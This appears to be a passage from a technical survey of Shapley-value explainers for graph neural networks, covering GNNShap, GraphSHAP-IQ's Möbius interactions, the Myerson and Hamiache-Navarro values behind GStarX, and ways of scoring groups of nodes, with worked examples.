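GNNShap also explains predictions for single nodes by regression, but it scores edges. Many graphs have far more edges than nodes, so GNNShap first discards edges that cannot affect the prediction. Earlier explainers kept every edge between nodes within $L$ steps of the target, including some that have no effect. For example, a two-layer GNN cannot carry a message to the target along an edge between two nodes that are both two steps away, because crossing that edge takes one layer and reaching the target takes two more.

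Akkas found that removing such edges cut the average number of players from 124 to 46 on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers. On a network of Facebook pages, the average fell from 7,374 to 948. Pruning does not change the remaining edges' exact Shapley values, because the removed edges are null players. But 46 edges still form about 70 trillion coalitions, so sampling remains necessary.

GNNShap differs from GraphSVX mainly in sampling coalitions of every size. It divides the budget among the sizes in proportion to $1/(s(n-s))$, as KernelSHAP does. For 30 edges and 25,000 samples, this rule assigns about 3,260 samples to single-edge coalitions, but only 30 such coalitions exist. GNNShap includes each of them once and gives the surplus to other sizes. The rule assigns about 420 samples to the 155 million possible coalitions of 15 edges, before any surplus is added. GNNShap then divides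 each size's total weight equally among its samples. It also adds the complement of every mask.

To isolate the effect of this choice, Akkas put GraphSVX's sampler into GNNShap's code. With 10,000 samples each, the two samplers were similarly good at finding the most important edges, but GNNShap's was much better at finding unimportant ones on all six data sets. (The later comparison of methods covers the fidelity scores behind this result.) A plausible reason is that an edge can seem to have no effect in small coalitions and seem redundant in large ones, but matter in medium-sized ones.

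Several shortcuts reduce the cost of the model calls:

- If a coalition contains no edge into the target, no message can arrive, and the output must equal that of the empty coalition. GNNShap skips these calls, which made up 23% to 29% of the samples.
- The remaining altered graphs go to the graphics processor (GPU) in batches of up to 1,024. The program treats a batch as one large graph with many disconnected parts, so a single pass through the GNN evaluates all of them.
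- The GPU also generates the masks in parallel. This is easier because GNNShap allows repeated coalitions and need not check whether each one is new.

Lee and colleagues use a shortcut similar to the first for ordinary tables. If a person's age determines their life stage, and the explainer fills in life stage from age, then the coalition containing only age is equivalent to the one containing both features, so one model call can serve both coalitions.

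GNNShap's scores can be positive or negative, and the sign can matter more than the size. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas, 2025) gives an example from Cora in which the edge with the largest effect on a node's prediction has a negative score, and removing it improves the prediction. An explainer that gives only non-negative scores would list this edge among the most important without showing that it works against the predicted class.

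The same work averages each edge's scores over all the nodes it affects and removes the lowest-scoring edges from the whole network. On Cora, removing 80% of the edges reduced accuracy by less than two percent. This is useful evidence that the scores, including their signs, carry information about the model. It does not show how close the scores are to exact Shapley values, and Akkas acknowledges that GNNShap's sampling does not guarantee how close they will be.

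### Möbius interactions

GraphSHAP-IQ, the method of Muschalik and colleagues, gives exact scores by first computing something more detailed than Shapley values. The Möbius interaction $m(S)$ is the part of the output that the members of $S$ produce jointly and that no smaller subset accounts for:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For a pair, this is the value of the pair minus the values of its two members. For three players, it is the value of all three, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single players. (The empty coalition is worth 0 here.) In the three-node example, the single nodes are all worth 0, so

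- $m(12) = 0.3 - 0 - 0 = 0.3$
- $m(13) = 0.3 - 0 - 0 = 0.3$
- $m(23) = 0$
- $m(123) = 0.9 - (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) + 0 = 0.3$

Adding up the interactions within a coalition gives back its value. For the full coalition, $0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9$. The Shapley values follow by dividing each interaction equally among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Node 1 gets half of the 0.3 from each of its two pairs and a third of the 0.3 from the triple, which makes $0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.40$. Nodes 2 and 3 each get $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$. The interactions contain more information than these scores, because many different games have the same Shapley values, including a purely additive model in which the nodes contribute 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25.

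A game with $n$ players has $2^n$ Möbius interactions, so computing Shapley values from them saves work only if we know in advance that most of them are zero.

### Why most interactions vanish in a GNN

Muschalik and colleagues prove that this holds when both the pooling step and the output layer are linear. Sum and mean pooling are linear, as is a single dense output layer with no nonlinear function after it. Under these conditions, $m(S) = 0$ unless some node's receptive field contains all of $S$. The GNN's layers can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

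The proof uses the fact that the final features of a node $i$, before pooling, depend only on which nodes in its receptive field are present. If a set $S$ includes a node $j$ outside that field, the subsets of $S$ can be grouped into pairs that differ only in whether they contain $j$. Both subsets in a pair give node $i$ the same features but have opposite signs in the formula for $m(S)$, so their terms cancel and the interaction is zero.

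This extends to the whole graph by linearity. The logit is a weighted sum of all nodes' final features plus a constant, so each of its interactions is the same weighted sum of the nodes' interactions. If $S$ does not fit inside any single node's receptive field, every term in the sum is zero.

The number of model calls follows directly. GraphSHAP-IQ lists every set that fits inside some receptive field and runs the GNN once for each. No further calls are necessary, because any subset of a listed set is also on the list. If $R_i$ is the receptive field of node $i$, the total is at most

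$$\sum_{i} 2^{|R_i|}$$

This grows exponentially with the size of the receptive fields, but only linearly with the number of nodes when that size is fixed.

Nitrobenzene has nine atoms other than hydrogen, which form 512 possible coalitions. With one layer, each atom's receptive field contains only the atom and its direct neighbors. 45 distinct coalitions fit inside at least one of these fields, so 45 model calls give exact Shapley values. With three layers, the receptive field of the carbon that carries the nitro group contains all nine atoms. Every coalition fits inside it, so the method needs all 512 calls.

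The reduction in model calls is much greater for larger molecules. Muschalik and colleagues explain a two-layer GCN's prediction for a 30-atom molecule from the larger mutagenicity data set with 7,693 model calls, about 140,000 times fewer than the roughly one billion that enumeration requires. On this data set, their method typically reduced the number of calls by a factor of around 100,000 with one layer, 10,000 with two and 100 with three. Many graphs with over 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 calls with one or two layers.

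GraphSHAP-IQ's exact computation is impractical for densely connected graphs. After one layer, a node with 50 neighbors has a receptive field of 51 nodes, and the method would have to run the GNN on all $2^{51}$ of its subsets. GraphSHAP-IQ therefore suits molecules, whose atoms have few bonds, much better than social networks. For dense graphs, Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximation that computes only interactions up to a chosen size and assigns the remainder to whole receptive fields. It beat the sampling methods when interactions among few nodes dominated.

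The theorem also depends on how one removes a node. Replacing features keeps the graph's structure fixed, so the argument about receptive fields holds. The argument can fail if one deletes nodes instead, because a GCN weights each neighbor by its degree. Deleting a node just outside the receptive field can therefore change the weights inside it.

L-Shapley, an earlier method, reduces computation by considering only coalitions near the node being scored, and SubgraphX has a similar cutoff. Muschalik and colleagues prove that L-Shapley is exact for the final features of a single node if it covers the full receptive field. It can still be inexact for the output of a whole graph, because two nodes can interact through a third node between them. In a one-layer GNN, neither oxygen of a nitro group is in the other's receptive field, but both are in the nitrogen's, so a cutoff at one step from an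 oxygen would miss their interaction.

### Findings from exact interactions

Muschalik and colleagues trained GNNs to recognize whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. In a 21-atom molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction belonged to exactly the six carbons of the ring. No smaller group of atoms accounts for that part of the output, so the model seems to have learned something about the ring as a whole. Scores for single atoms could not have shown this, because they would have divided the credit among the six carbons as if each had contributed separately.

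The theorem implies that a two-layer GNN with a linear readout cannot have a six-way interaction for a benzene ring. Opposite atoms in the ring are three steps apart, so each atom's embedding depends on only five of the six ring atoms. But the two-layer GATs were almost as accurate as the three-layer ones (85.1% and 85.7%), and one-layer GATs reached 83.1%, so most benzene molecules in this data set must be recognizable from smaller pieces. The six-way interaction therefore shows how one model treats one molecule, and the task does not seem to require it.

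They also examined pyridine, which has a nitrogen in place of one of benzene's carbons. The model correctly classified it as not benzene. The Shapley values highlighted the nitrogen, but its Möbius interaction as a single atom was zero, so all of its credit came from its joint effects with other atoms. This makes chemical sense, since a nitrogen is evidence against a benzene ring only if it is part of the ring.

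In the 30-atom mutagenic molecule, interactions along the bonds of the nitro groups contributed the most, and the nitrogen atoms alone contributed less. This fits the earlier example in which GStarX selected only the oxygens of such groups. In both cases, a list of important atoms doesn't show how the model combines them.

### Nonlinear readouts

The linearity condition excludes some common models. Duval and Malliaros used maximum pooling in the GNNs they tested for graph classification. The condition also excludes probabilities, because the softmax function is nonlinear. Suppose two distant nodes each add 1 to one class's logit, which is otherwise 0, and the other class's logit is always 0. In logits, their interaction is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. In probabilities, the values are 0.500 with neither node, 0.731 with one and 0.881 with both, so the interaction is $0.881 - 0.731 - 0.731 + 0.500 = -0.081$,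 even if the nodes never exchange a message.

Muschalik and colleagues tested how much the readout matters in practice by training two versions of a two-layer GCN on the mutagenicity data, one with a linear readout and the other with a two-layer neural network as the readout. The two were about equally accurate, but their Möbius interactions differed substantially. With the nonlinear readout, many interactions involved sets of atoms that did not fit inside any receptive field. GraphSHAP-IQ would set these interactions to zero, so its scores would not be exact.

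The simpler scores for atoms and pairs were similar for the two models, and both pointed to the nitro group. The readout may therefore make little difference to a user who only wants to know which atoms matter, though one comparison on one data set isn't enough to establish that. Muschalik and colleagues warn that several other explainers based on game theory, including SubgraphX and GStarX, implicitly assume that interactions beyond the receptive fields are negligible. When that assumption fails and the graph is too large for enumeration, one has to sample or approximate the whole game, for example with the graph-shaped surrogate of Heidari and Rabusseau.

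## Values that depend on the graph's connections: Myerson, Hamiache-Navarro and GStarX

GraphSVX, GNNShap and GraphSHAP-IQ are all based on the Shapley value, which weights coalitions by size alone and ignores the edges between nodes. Zhang and colleagues think this is a poor fit for graphs, so GStarX uses a formula that accounts for which nodes can reach each other. The Myerson value is the best known of several such formulas in game theory.

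### The objection to weighting by size

The main example is the Graph-SST2 sentence "is still quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". Its graph connects "not" and "good" only through "bad". But the Shapley value of "good" also counts what the word adds to coalitions that contain "not" and lack "bad". A model might treat the two words together as "not good", which would lower the score of a word that makes the sentence positive. Zhang and colleagues want "not" and "good" to interact only when "bad" is also in the coalition to link them.

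They report a normalized score for "good" of 0.115 from GStarX and 0.037 from GraphSVX, which fits their account. But the methods also differ in how they remove nodes and sample coalitions, so the gap may have other causes. A more direct test would run the GNN on just "not" and "good". Without "bad", no message can pass between the two words, so any "not good" effect would have to come from the readout.

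Some Shapley methods use the graph to drop nodes outside the receptive field. Zhang and colleagues argue that this drops nothing when the GNN has enough layers to span the whole graph. These methods still weight coalitions of the remaining nodes only by size.

### The Myerson value

In 1977 the economist Roger Myerson proposed that players can cooperate only if a chain of edges inside their coalition connects them. A coalition that falls apart into several connected pieces, called components, is then worth the sum of what the pieces achieve separately:

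$$v_G(S) = \sum_{T \in S/G} v(T)$$

where $S/G$ is the set of components of $S$ in the graph $G$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game $v_G$.

On the three-node path, only the value of the coalition of nodes 1 and 3 changes. They have no edge between them, so $v_G(13) = v(1) + v(3) = 0$ instead of 0.3. The Shapley formula then gives scores of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.20, compared with 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25 before. In terms of Möbius interactions, the 0.3 that nodes 1 and 3 produced as a pair now belongs to all three nodes, so node 2 gets a third of it.

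If every node has an edge to every other, every coalition is connected and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value, as Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*. The two values are also equal for some GNNs on sparse graphs. Suppose we delete the nodes outside the coalition, sum the final features of those that remain, and use one linear layer to produce a logit. Messages cannot cross between components, so each node has the same final features as if its component were the whole graph. After we subtract the output for an empty graph from each logit, the coalition's logit is therefore exactly the sum of its components' logits, and $v_G = v$.

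With node deletion, therefore, the two values can differ only if the model's readout has mean or maximum pooling, a nonlinear output layer, or a softmax. GStarX's experiments meet this condition because their GCNs use mean or maximum pooling and the payoff is a probability.

Two conditions determine the Myerson value uniquely:

- **Component efficiency:** within each component of the graph, the scores add up to the value of that component.
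- **Fairness:** deleting an edge changes the scores of the two nodes it joined by the same amount.

Cutting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 leaves node 3 alone with a score of 0, while nodes 1 and 2 split their 0.3 equally. Node 2 drops from 0.35 to 0.15 and node 3 from 0.20 to 0, so each loses 0.20, as fairness requires.

Zhang and colleagues object that fairness is unrealistic when an edge connects a hub to a leaf (a node with a single edge). In their example sentence, cutting the edge between "good" and "quite" isolates "quite", which is neutral by itself, so its score should change a lot. The score of "good" should change less, because the word is positive on its own and has other neighbours. They therefore prefer the Hamiache-Navarro value, although it does not give the result they want, as the path example will show.

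The Myerson value needs model outputs only for connected coalitions. Skibski, Michalak and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games*, presented the first general algorithm for computing it. For a connected coalition $S$ of $s$ nodes, let $N(S)$ be the nodes outside $S$ that have an edge into it, and let $q$ be their number. The Myerson value of node $i$ is then

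$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(s-1)!\,q!}{(s+q)!}\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S:\, i \in N(S)} \frac{s!\,(q-1)!}{(s+q)!}\,v(S)$$

where both sums run over connected coalitions. Imagine again that the nodes arrive in random order. The first fraction is the probability that $i$ completes the component $S$, which requires the rest of $S$ to arrive before $i$ and all the neighbours of $S$ to arrive after it. The second is the probability that $S$ is already a complete component when its neighbour $i$ arrives and absorbs it. For node 3 on the path, the full coalition adds $\tfrac13 \times 0.9 = 0.30$ and the coalition of nodes 1 and 2 subtracts $\tfrac13 \times 0.3 = 0.10$. The other terms are zero, which leaves 0.20.

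In nitrobenzene, 101 of the 511 non-empty coalitions of the nine atoms are connected. Considering only connected coalitions saves more computation in long, thin molecules. However, *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) points out that the number of these coalitions can still grow exponentially, which makes exact computation infeasible for many social networks.

Chemists already use the Myerson value to explain GNNs. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches* applies it to models for drug discovery and emphasizes that the atoms' scores add up to the prediction. The documentation of Chemprop, a package that predicts molecular properties, includes a tutorial on the same technique and recommends sampling for larger graphs.

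### The Hamiache-Navarro value

The game theorists Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro published a different value in 2020, usually called the HN value. It does not require fairness. It starts from the surplus $p(j,S)$, the amount by which a coalition $S$ and a neighbouring node $j$ are worth more together than separately. A connected coalition can claim part of each surplus it helps to create, so its value rises to

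$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j \in N(S)} p(j,S)$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number. A disconnected coalition is worth the sum of its components, as in the Myerson value. The new game $v^*$ is the associated game of $v$. It has surpluses of its own, so we can apply the same rule to it, and then again to the result.

The table follows the three-node path with $\tau = 0.1$.

| Round | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(3)$ | $v(12)$ | $v(23)$ | $v(123)$ |
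|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.066 | 0.006 | 0.414 | 0.168 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.321 | 0.094 | 0.661 | 0.495 | 0.900 |
| limit | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

In the first round, nodes 1 and 2 each receive a tenth of the 0.3 they produce together. Node 3 gets nothing, because it produces no surplus with node 2 alone. But the pair of nodes 2 and 3 receives a tenth of the 0.9 it produces with node 1. This gives the pair a surplus of its own, and node 3 gets its first credit from that surplus in the second round.

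In the limit, no surplus remains, so every coalition is worth the sum of its members' values. The single nodes' values, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15, then serve as their scores. They add up to 0.9, the value of the full coalition, which never changes because the full coalition has no outside neighbours.

Each round is a linear operation, which we can write as $v^* = Hv$. Here $v$ is the list of all coalition values and $H$ is a matrix with one row and one column per coalition. The limit game is

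$$\tilde v = \lim_{p \to \infty} H^p v$$

and the HN value of node $i$ is $\tilde v(i)$. The matrix depends on the graph and on $\tau$, but not on the GNN. If $\tau$ is small enough for the powers of $H$ to converge, the limit does not depend on $\tau$ either.

The HN value is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. Associated consistency requires a game and its associated game to have the same scores. The inessential-game axiom gives each player its own value when every coalition is worth the sum of its members' values. Continuity requires that when a series of games converges, the scores converge too. The rule is unique because associated consistency keeps the scores the same in every round, continuity extends this to the limit game, and the inessential-game axiom fixes the scores there.

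*Matrix analysis for associated consistency in cooperative game theory* (Xu, Driessen and Sun, 2006) studies an earlier theorem by Hamiache that characterizes the Shapley value in the same way. In that theorem's associated game, a coalition can claim part of its surplus with every outside player, whether or not an edge joins them. The HN value therefore equals the Shapley value on a complete graph, as the Myerson value does.

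### Three divisions of the same output

All three values are weighted averages of the marginal contributions of a node. For node 1 on the path, the weights are as follows.

| Nodes already present | Marginal contribution of node 1 | Shapley | Myerson | HN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
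| **Score of node 1** | | **0.40** | **0.35** | **0.30** |

The Myerson value treats node 1 joining node 3 as if node 1 had arrived alone, so the weight of 1/6 for that case moves to the top row. The HN value also reduces the weight of the last row from 1/3 to 1/4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reduction to the distance between nodes 1 and 3, which can cooperate only through node 2.

| Value | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
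|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Myerson | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| HN | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Depending on the rule, the most important node is therefore node 1, a tie between nodes 1 and 2, or node 2. The Myerson and HN values both split the 0.3 that nodes 1 and 2 produce as a pair equally between those two nodes. The remaining 0.6 needs all three nodes. Of this, the Myerson value gives each node 0.20, while the HN value gives 0.30 to the middle node and 0.15 to each end node.

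### Whether the middle node deserves the extra credit

The argument for giving node 2 more is that nodes 1 and 3 can exchange messages only through it. Zhang and colleagues also see a close parallel between the HN value and a GNN. For a single node, one round of the HN rule adds to its value a share of the surpluses from its neighbours, just as one layer of message passing adds up messages from its neighbours. In both, nearby nodes influence each other more than distant ones.

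The parallel is not very strong, though. A GNN stops after a fixed number of layers, while the HN rule repeats until nothing changes, whatever the network's depth. The rule also propagates the finished model's outputs and does not use the computations inside its layers.

Bui and colleagues give a different argument for using any value that ignores disconnected coalitions. They worry that disconnected graphs are too unlike the training data for the model's output to mean much. Their own method uses the Myerson-Taylor index, which extends the Myerson value to groups of nodes.

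This is a reasonable concern, but connected fragments can be just as unlike the model's training data. A single carbon atom is connected, and no training set of nitro compounds contains one as a whole molecule. Adding up the components' values can also produce a total that no output could have. Suppose two separate fragments of a molecule each get a 90% probability of being mutagenic, and GStarX subtracts a constant of 0.67. Each fragment is worth 0.23, so the two together are worth 0.46, even though an output of 100% would be worth only 0.33.

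The argument against the extra credit is that nodes 2 and 3 contribute equally to the model's output when added to any coalition of the other nodes, so they are equally important if importance means how much the output depends on a node.

The outputs may also already reflect a node's position. In the simple model of the nitro group, the drop in output when we delete the nitrogen reflects its role in joining the two oxygens. The output drops to 0 whichever atom we delete, and the Shapley and Myerson values both give each atom 1/3. The HN value instead gives the nitrogen 1/2 and each oxygen 1/4, which seems to count the nitrogen's position twice. Muschalik and colleagues likewise keep the standard Shapley formula, and use the structure of the graph and the GNN to determine which interactions can exist.

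The HN value also pays surprisingly little attention to how the middle node works with its neighbours. On any three-node path, its score is

$$\tilde v(2) = \tfrac12\bigl[v(123) + v(2) - v(1) - v(3)\bigr]$$

so the values of the pairs make no difference. In the example, node 2 would still score 0.45 if it and node 1 were worth 0.9 without node 3, or if they were worth nothing.

Nor does the HN value meet the objection to fairness that led to its adoption. When we cut the edge between nodes 2 and 3, the HN score of the middle node falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and that of the end node from 0.15 to 0. The better-connected node loses 0.30 and the leaf only 0.15, which is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues wanted for "good" and "quite". The leaf does lose a larger share of its score, but this is equally true of the Myerson value. In general, the middle node of a three-node path loses more than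 node 3 by

$$\tfrac14\bigl[p(3,\{1,2\}) - p(3,\{2\})\bigr]$$

If "quite" strengthens "good" by the same amount whatever other words are present, this difference is zero and the two scores change equally, as fairness requires.

Position can easily dominate a ranking in a social network. Skibski and colleagues ranked the members of the 36-person network responsible for the World Trade Center attacks, using a rule that gives every disconnected group a value of zero and therefore strongly favours people who hold groups together. When they shuffled the weights that represented intelligence about each person, the top six changed in only 3% of 600 trials, compared with more than 80% under the Myerson value. A similar test of GStarX could compare its scores for a trained GNN with its scores for one with random weights. If the rankings were much the same, they would depend mostly on the graph.

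Heidari and Rabusseau treat the choice between the Shapley and Myerson values as a modelling decision, like the choice of how to remove a node, and this seems right. The Shapley value is better for someone who wants to know how the model responds to every combination of nodes. A chemist who considers disconnected fragments meaningless has a reason to prefer the Myerson value. The case for the HN value is weaker, because it also requires accepting that a node deserves more credit for being in the middle, even when the output needs all the nodes equally.

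### How GStarX computes its scores

GStarX takes a trained GNN and one graph, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the GNN on the whole graph to find the predicted class.
2. Set the value of each coalition to the probability of that class with the other nodes deleted, minus the constant $c$ from before.
3. If the graph has at most $m = 10$ nodes, run the GNN on every coalition, build the matrix $H$ and compute the exact HN value.
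4. If the graph is larger, sample $J$ small subgraphs, compute the HN value within each one, and give every node the average of its scores in the samples that contain it.
5. Sort the nodes by score and keep the highest-scoring ones, up to a chosen share of the graph.

To compute the value exactly, GStarX squares $H$ repeatedly until the matrix stops changing. Ten squarings equal 1,024 rounds of the surplus rule, which is more than enough for the path.

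The parameter $\tau$ has to be small enough for this to converge. On a complete graph, each round multiplies different parts of the game by $1-2\tau$, $1-3\tau$ and so on up to $1-n\tau$. If $\tau$ is above $2/n$, the last factor is below −1, and the values oscillate by growing amounts. For other graphs, the upper bound on $\tau$ depends on the graph. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau = 0.01$ because all their graphs have fewer than 200 nodes. This is smaller than necessary, because GStarX never builds the matrix for more than 10 nodes, and for a complete graph of that size anything below 0.2 would work.

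The limit of 10 nodes keeps $H$ to a practical size. A graph with 10 nodes has 1,023 non-empty coalitions, so $H$ has about a million entries. For a typical MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms, $H$ would have about 69 billion. The average graph in MUTAG, BBBP, BACE and BA-2Motifs has well over 10 nodes, so most of GStarX's published scores for these data sets come from the sampling step.

### What the sampled average leaves out

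Zhang and colleagues call the sampling step a Monte Carlo approximation and set $J = n$, so there are as many samples as nodes. In their pseudocode, every sample has fewer than $m$ nodes, which means at most nine. Each node therefore appears in at most nine samples on average, however large the graph is, and its scores can be noisy.

More samples would reduce the noise, but they would not make the average converge to the HN value. After the first step, GStarX never runs the GNN on a coalition of more than nine nodes. In a 34-atom BACE molecule, an effect that needs ten atoms at once therefore cannot influence the scores. The redundancy of a second nitro group also cannot influence them if the two groups are too far apart to fit in the same sample.

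The three-node path shows how much this can matter. Suppose samples can have at most two nodes, and we average over the two connected pairs. Nodes 1 and 2 get 0.15 each in their pair, and nodes 2 and 3 get 0 each in theirs. Node 2 is in both pairs, so its average is 0.075.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact HN value | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Average over connected pairs | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.225 |

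The average reverses the order of nodes 1 and 2, and the scores no longer add up to the output. (The pseudocode does not specify that samples must be connected. If we include the pair of nodes 1 and 3, whose members both score 0, nodes 1 and 2 tie at 0.075.)

The reversal probably occurs in other examples too. Every connected sample of two or more nodes that includes a leaf also includes the leaf's only neighbour. A central node appears in samples with some of its neighbours and without others, so many of its samples lack the partner it needs. Averaging can therefore reduce the credit central nodes receive, even though the exact HN value gives them more.

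Sampling can avoid this kind of error. For the Myerson value, one can add all the nodes one at a time in random order and record how much $v_G$ changes with each addition. Every order runs from the empty graph to the full one, so each node's average change over many orders converges to its exact value.

Zhang and colleagues' results on larger graphs are therefore evidence about averages over small fragments. Such averages may be useful, especially if a model relies on small groups of atoms, as in the molecule for which GStarX selected only oxygens. But good results do not show that the HN value is the right way to divide credit, because GStarX does not compute it for most molecules.

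### The C-Shapley formula and its correction

The idea of using only connected coalitions to explain a neural network predates GStarX. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) used it in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* to explain predictions about text and images with fewer model calls. One of their examples is a negative film review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining." The Shapley value of "not" requires the model's output for fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occur in real text. They suggest that "not" contributes about as much to that fragment as to "not heartwarming", an unbroken piece of the sentence.

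Their C-Shapley score for a feature $i$ therefore uses only connected coalitions within $k$ steps of $i$:

$$\sum_{U \ni i} \frac{2}{(u+2)(u+1)u}\,\bigl[v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

where $u$ is the number of features in $U$. For text, these coalitions are runs of consecutive words, so scoring all $d$ words takes on the order of $k^2 d$ model calls. Chen and colleagues present connectedness as a shortcut to the Shapley value, and prove that the expected error is small when words far apart have little statistical dependence. This is a more modest claim than the one behind GStarX, in which connectedness is part of what makes a score correct.

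Chen and colleagues define the formula for any graph. They also state that it equals the Myerson value when $k$ is large enough to cover the whole graph, if the outputs of disconnected pieces add up. Zhang and colleagues found that this equality is wrong, because the proof assumes that exactly two edges lead out of $U$. That is true for a run of words in the middle of a sentence, but not for one at the beginning or for the whole sentence. For node 1 on the three-node path, the formula gives weights of 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30 to the connected coalitions of one, two and three nodes, while the Myerson weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. As a result, node 1 gets a value of 0.055 instead of 0.35.

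Their corrected weight for a coalition with $l$ edges leading out of it is

$$\frac{l}{(u+l)(u+l-1)\cdots u}$$

or one over the total number of nodes if $l = 0$. This gives the right answer on the path, but it is still not correct for general graphs. The weights of Skibski and colleagues, published eight years before GStarX, imply that the correct one is

$$\frac{(u-1)!\,q!}{(u+q)!}$$

where $q$ is the number of outside neighbours. There are two differences. The numerator of the corrected formula should contain $l!$ instead of $l$. The factorial is present in the derivation by Zhang and colleagues until the last step, and losing it does no harm when $l$ is 1 or 2. The formula should also count neighbouring nodes instead of edges, which matters when one outside node has two edges into the coalition.

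Both errors appear in nitrobenzene. The nitrogen has three neighbours, so the coalition containing only the nitrogen should have a weight of 1/4, the probability that it arrives before all of them. The corrected formula gives 1/8. The coalition of the five ring carbons that do not carry the nitro group has one outside neighbour, the sixth carbon, which is bonded to two of them. Its weight should be 1/30, but the formula gives 1/105. Branches and rings are common in molecules, so anyone computing Myerson values for them should use the weights of Skibski and colleagues.

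Neither error affects GStarX's scores, which do not use this formula. The original mistake probably had little effect on Chen and colleagues' experiments either, because for both text and images they fitted a regression to the outputs of connected coalitions instead of applying the formula directly.

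## How to score a group of nodes

The scores so far belong to single nodes or edges, but an explanation is usually a group of nodes, such as a nitro group or a phrase. There are three main ways to score a group:

- Add up the Shapley values of its nodes.
- Treat the whole group as one player, called a merged player, and compute that player's Shapley value, as SubgraphX does.
- Add up the interactions between pairs of nodes inside the group. MAGE, the method of Bui and colleagues, uses a version of this.

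### Three scores for the same pair

Suppose we want to score nodes 1 and 2 of the three-node path as a group. Their Shapley values are 0.40 and 0.25, which add up to 0.65.

If we merge nodes 1 and 2, only two players remain, the pair and node 3. Half the time the pair arrives first and contributes $v(12) = 0.3$. Otherwise it joins node 3 and contributes $v(123) - v(3) = 0.9$. The merged player's value is the average, 0.60.

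Adding up pairwise interactions requires a rule for dividing the joint effects of three or more nodes among pairs. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides each such effect equally among all the pairs it contains. On the path, the three nodes jointly produce 0.3, so each pair gets 0.1. Nodes 1 and 2 also produce 0.3 as a pair, so their score is 0.40.

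| Group | Output of the group alone | Sum of node values | Merged player | Sum of pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nodes 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| nodes 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| all three nodes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The simplest score is the network's output when it is given only the group. Yuan and colleagues considered this score for SubgraphX but rejected it because it ignores how the group interacts with the rest of the graph.

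### When the scores agree

The scores differ only in how they treat Möbius interactions that cross the group's boundary. Suppose an interaction has $a$ members inside the group and $b$ outside. The Shapley value divides it equally among all its members, so the sum of node values gives the group a share of $a/(a+b)$. Merging turns the $a$ inside members into one player, whose share is $1/(b+1)$. The pairwise sum counts only pairs with both members inside, so its share is

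$$\frac{a(a-1)}{(a+b)(a+b-1)}$$

| Members inside | Members outside | Sum of node values | Merged player | Pairwise sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The sum of node values therefore equals the merged player's value if the model has no interactions among more than two nodes. On the path, the gap between 0.65 and 0.60 comes entirely from the 0.3 that all three nodes produce together. Summing gives nodes 1 and 2 two-thirds of that 0.3, while merging gives them half.

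Even when nodes interact only in pairs, the pairwise sum can differ from the other two scores because it leaves out pairs with one node inside the group and one outside. In this case, the pairwise sum equals the output of the group alone, which is the score that Yuan and colleagues rejected. The merged player's value is halfway between that output and the drop in output caused by removing the group.

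*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang) defines an attribution conflict as a difference between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores. It traces such conflicts to interactions and proposes an extension of the Shapley value to deal with them. The two scores can both be correct, though, because they may measure different things. The sum of node values is the share of the output these nodes receive when we divide it among all the nodes. The merged value measures how much the group contributes when its nodes are either all present or all absent.

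Merging has an advantage when the goal is to find a complete piece of a graph. In the benzene example, the GNN had a large positive interaction among all six carbons of the ring. Summing node values gives a group of five of those carbons 5/6 of that interaction, while merging them gives the group only 1/2. Adding the sixth carbon doubles the merged player's share, so merging favors keeping the ring whole more strongly during a search.

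A disadvantage of merging is that each group's score comes from a different game. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is complete and 0 otherwise. If we merge one group, the atoms of the other remain separate players. The merged group contributes 1 unless all three of those atoms have already arrived, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its value is 3/4. The other group also gets 3/4 when we merge it instead. The two scores add up to 1.5, although the output is only 1. (The sum of node values gives each group 1/2.)

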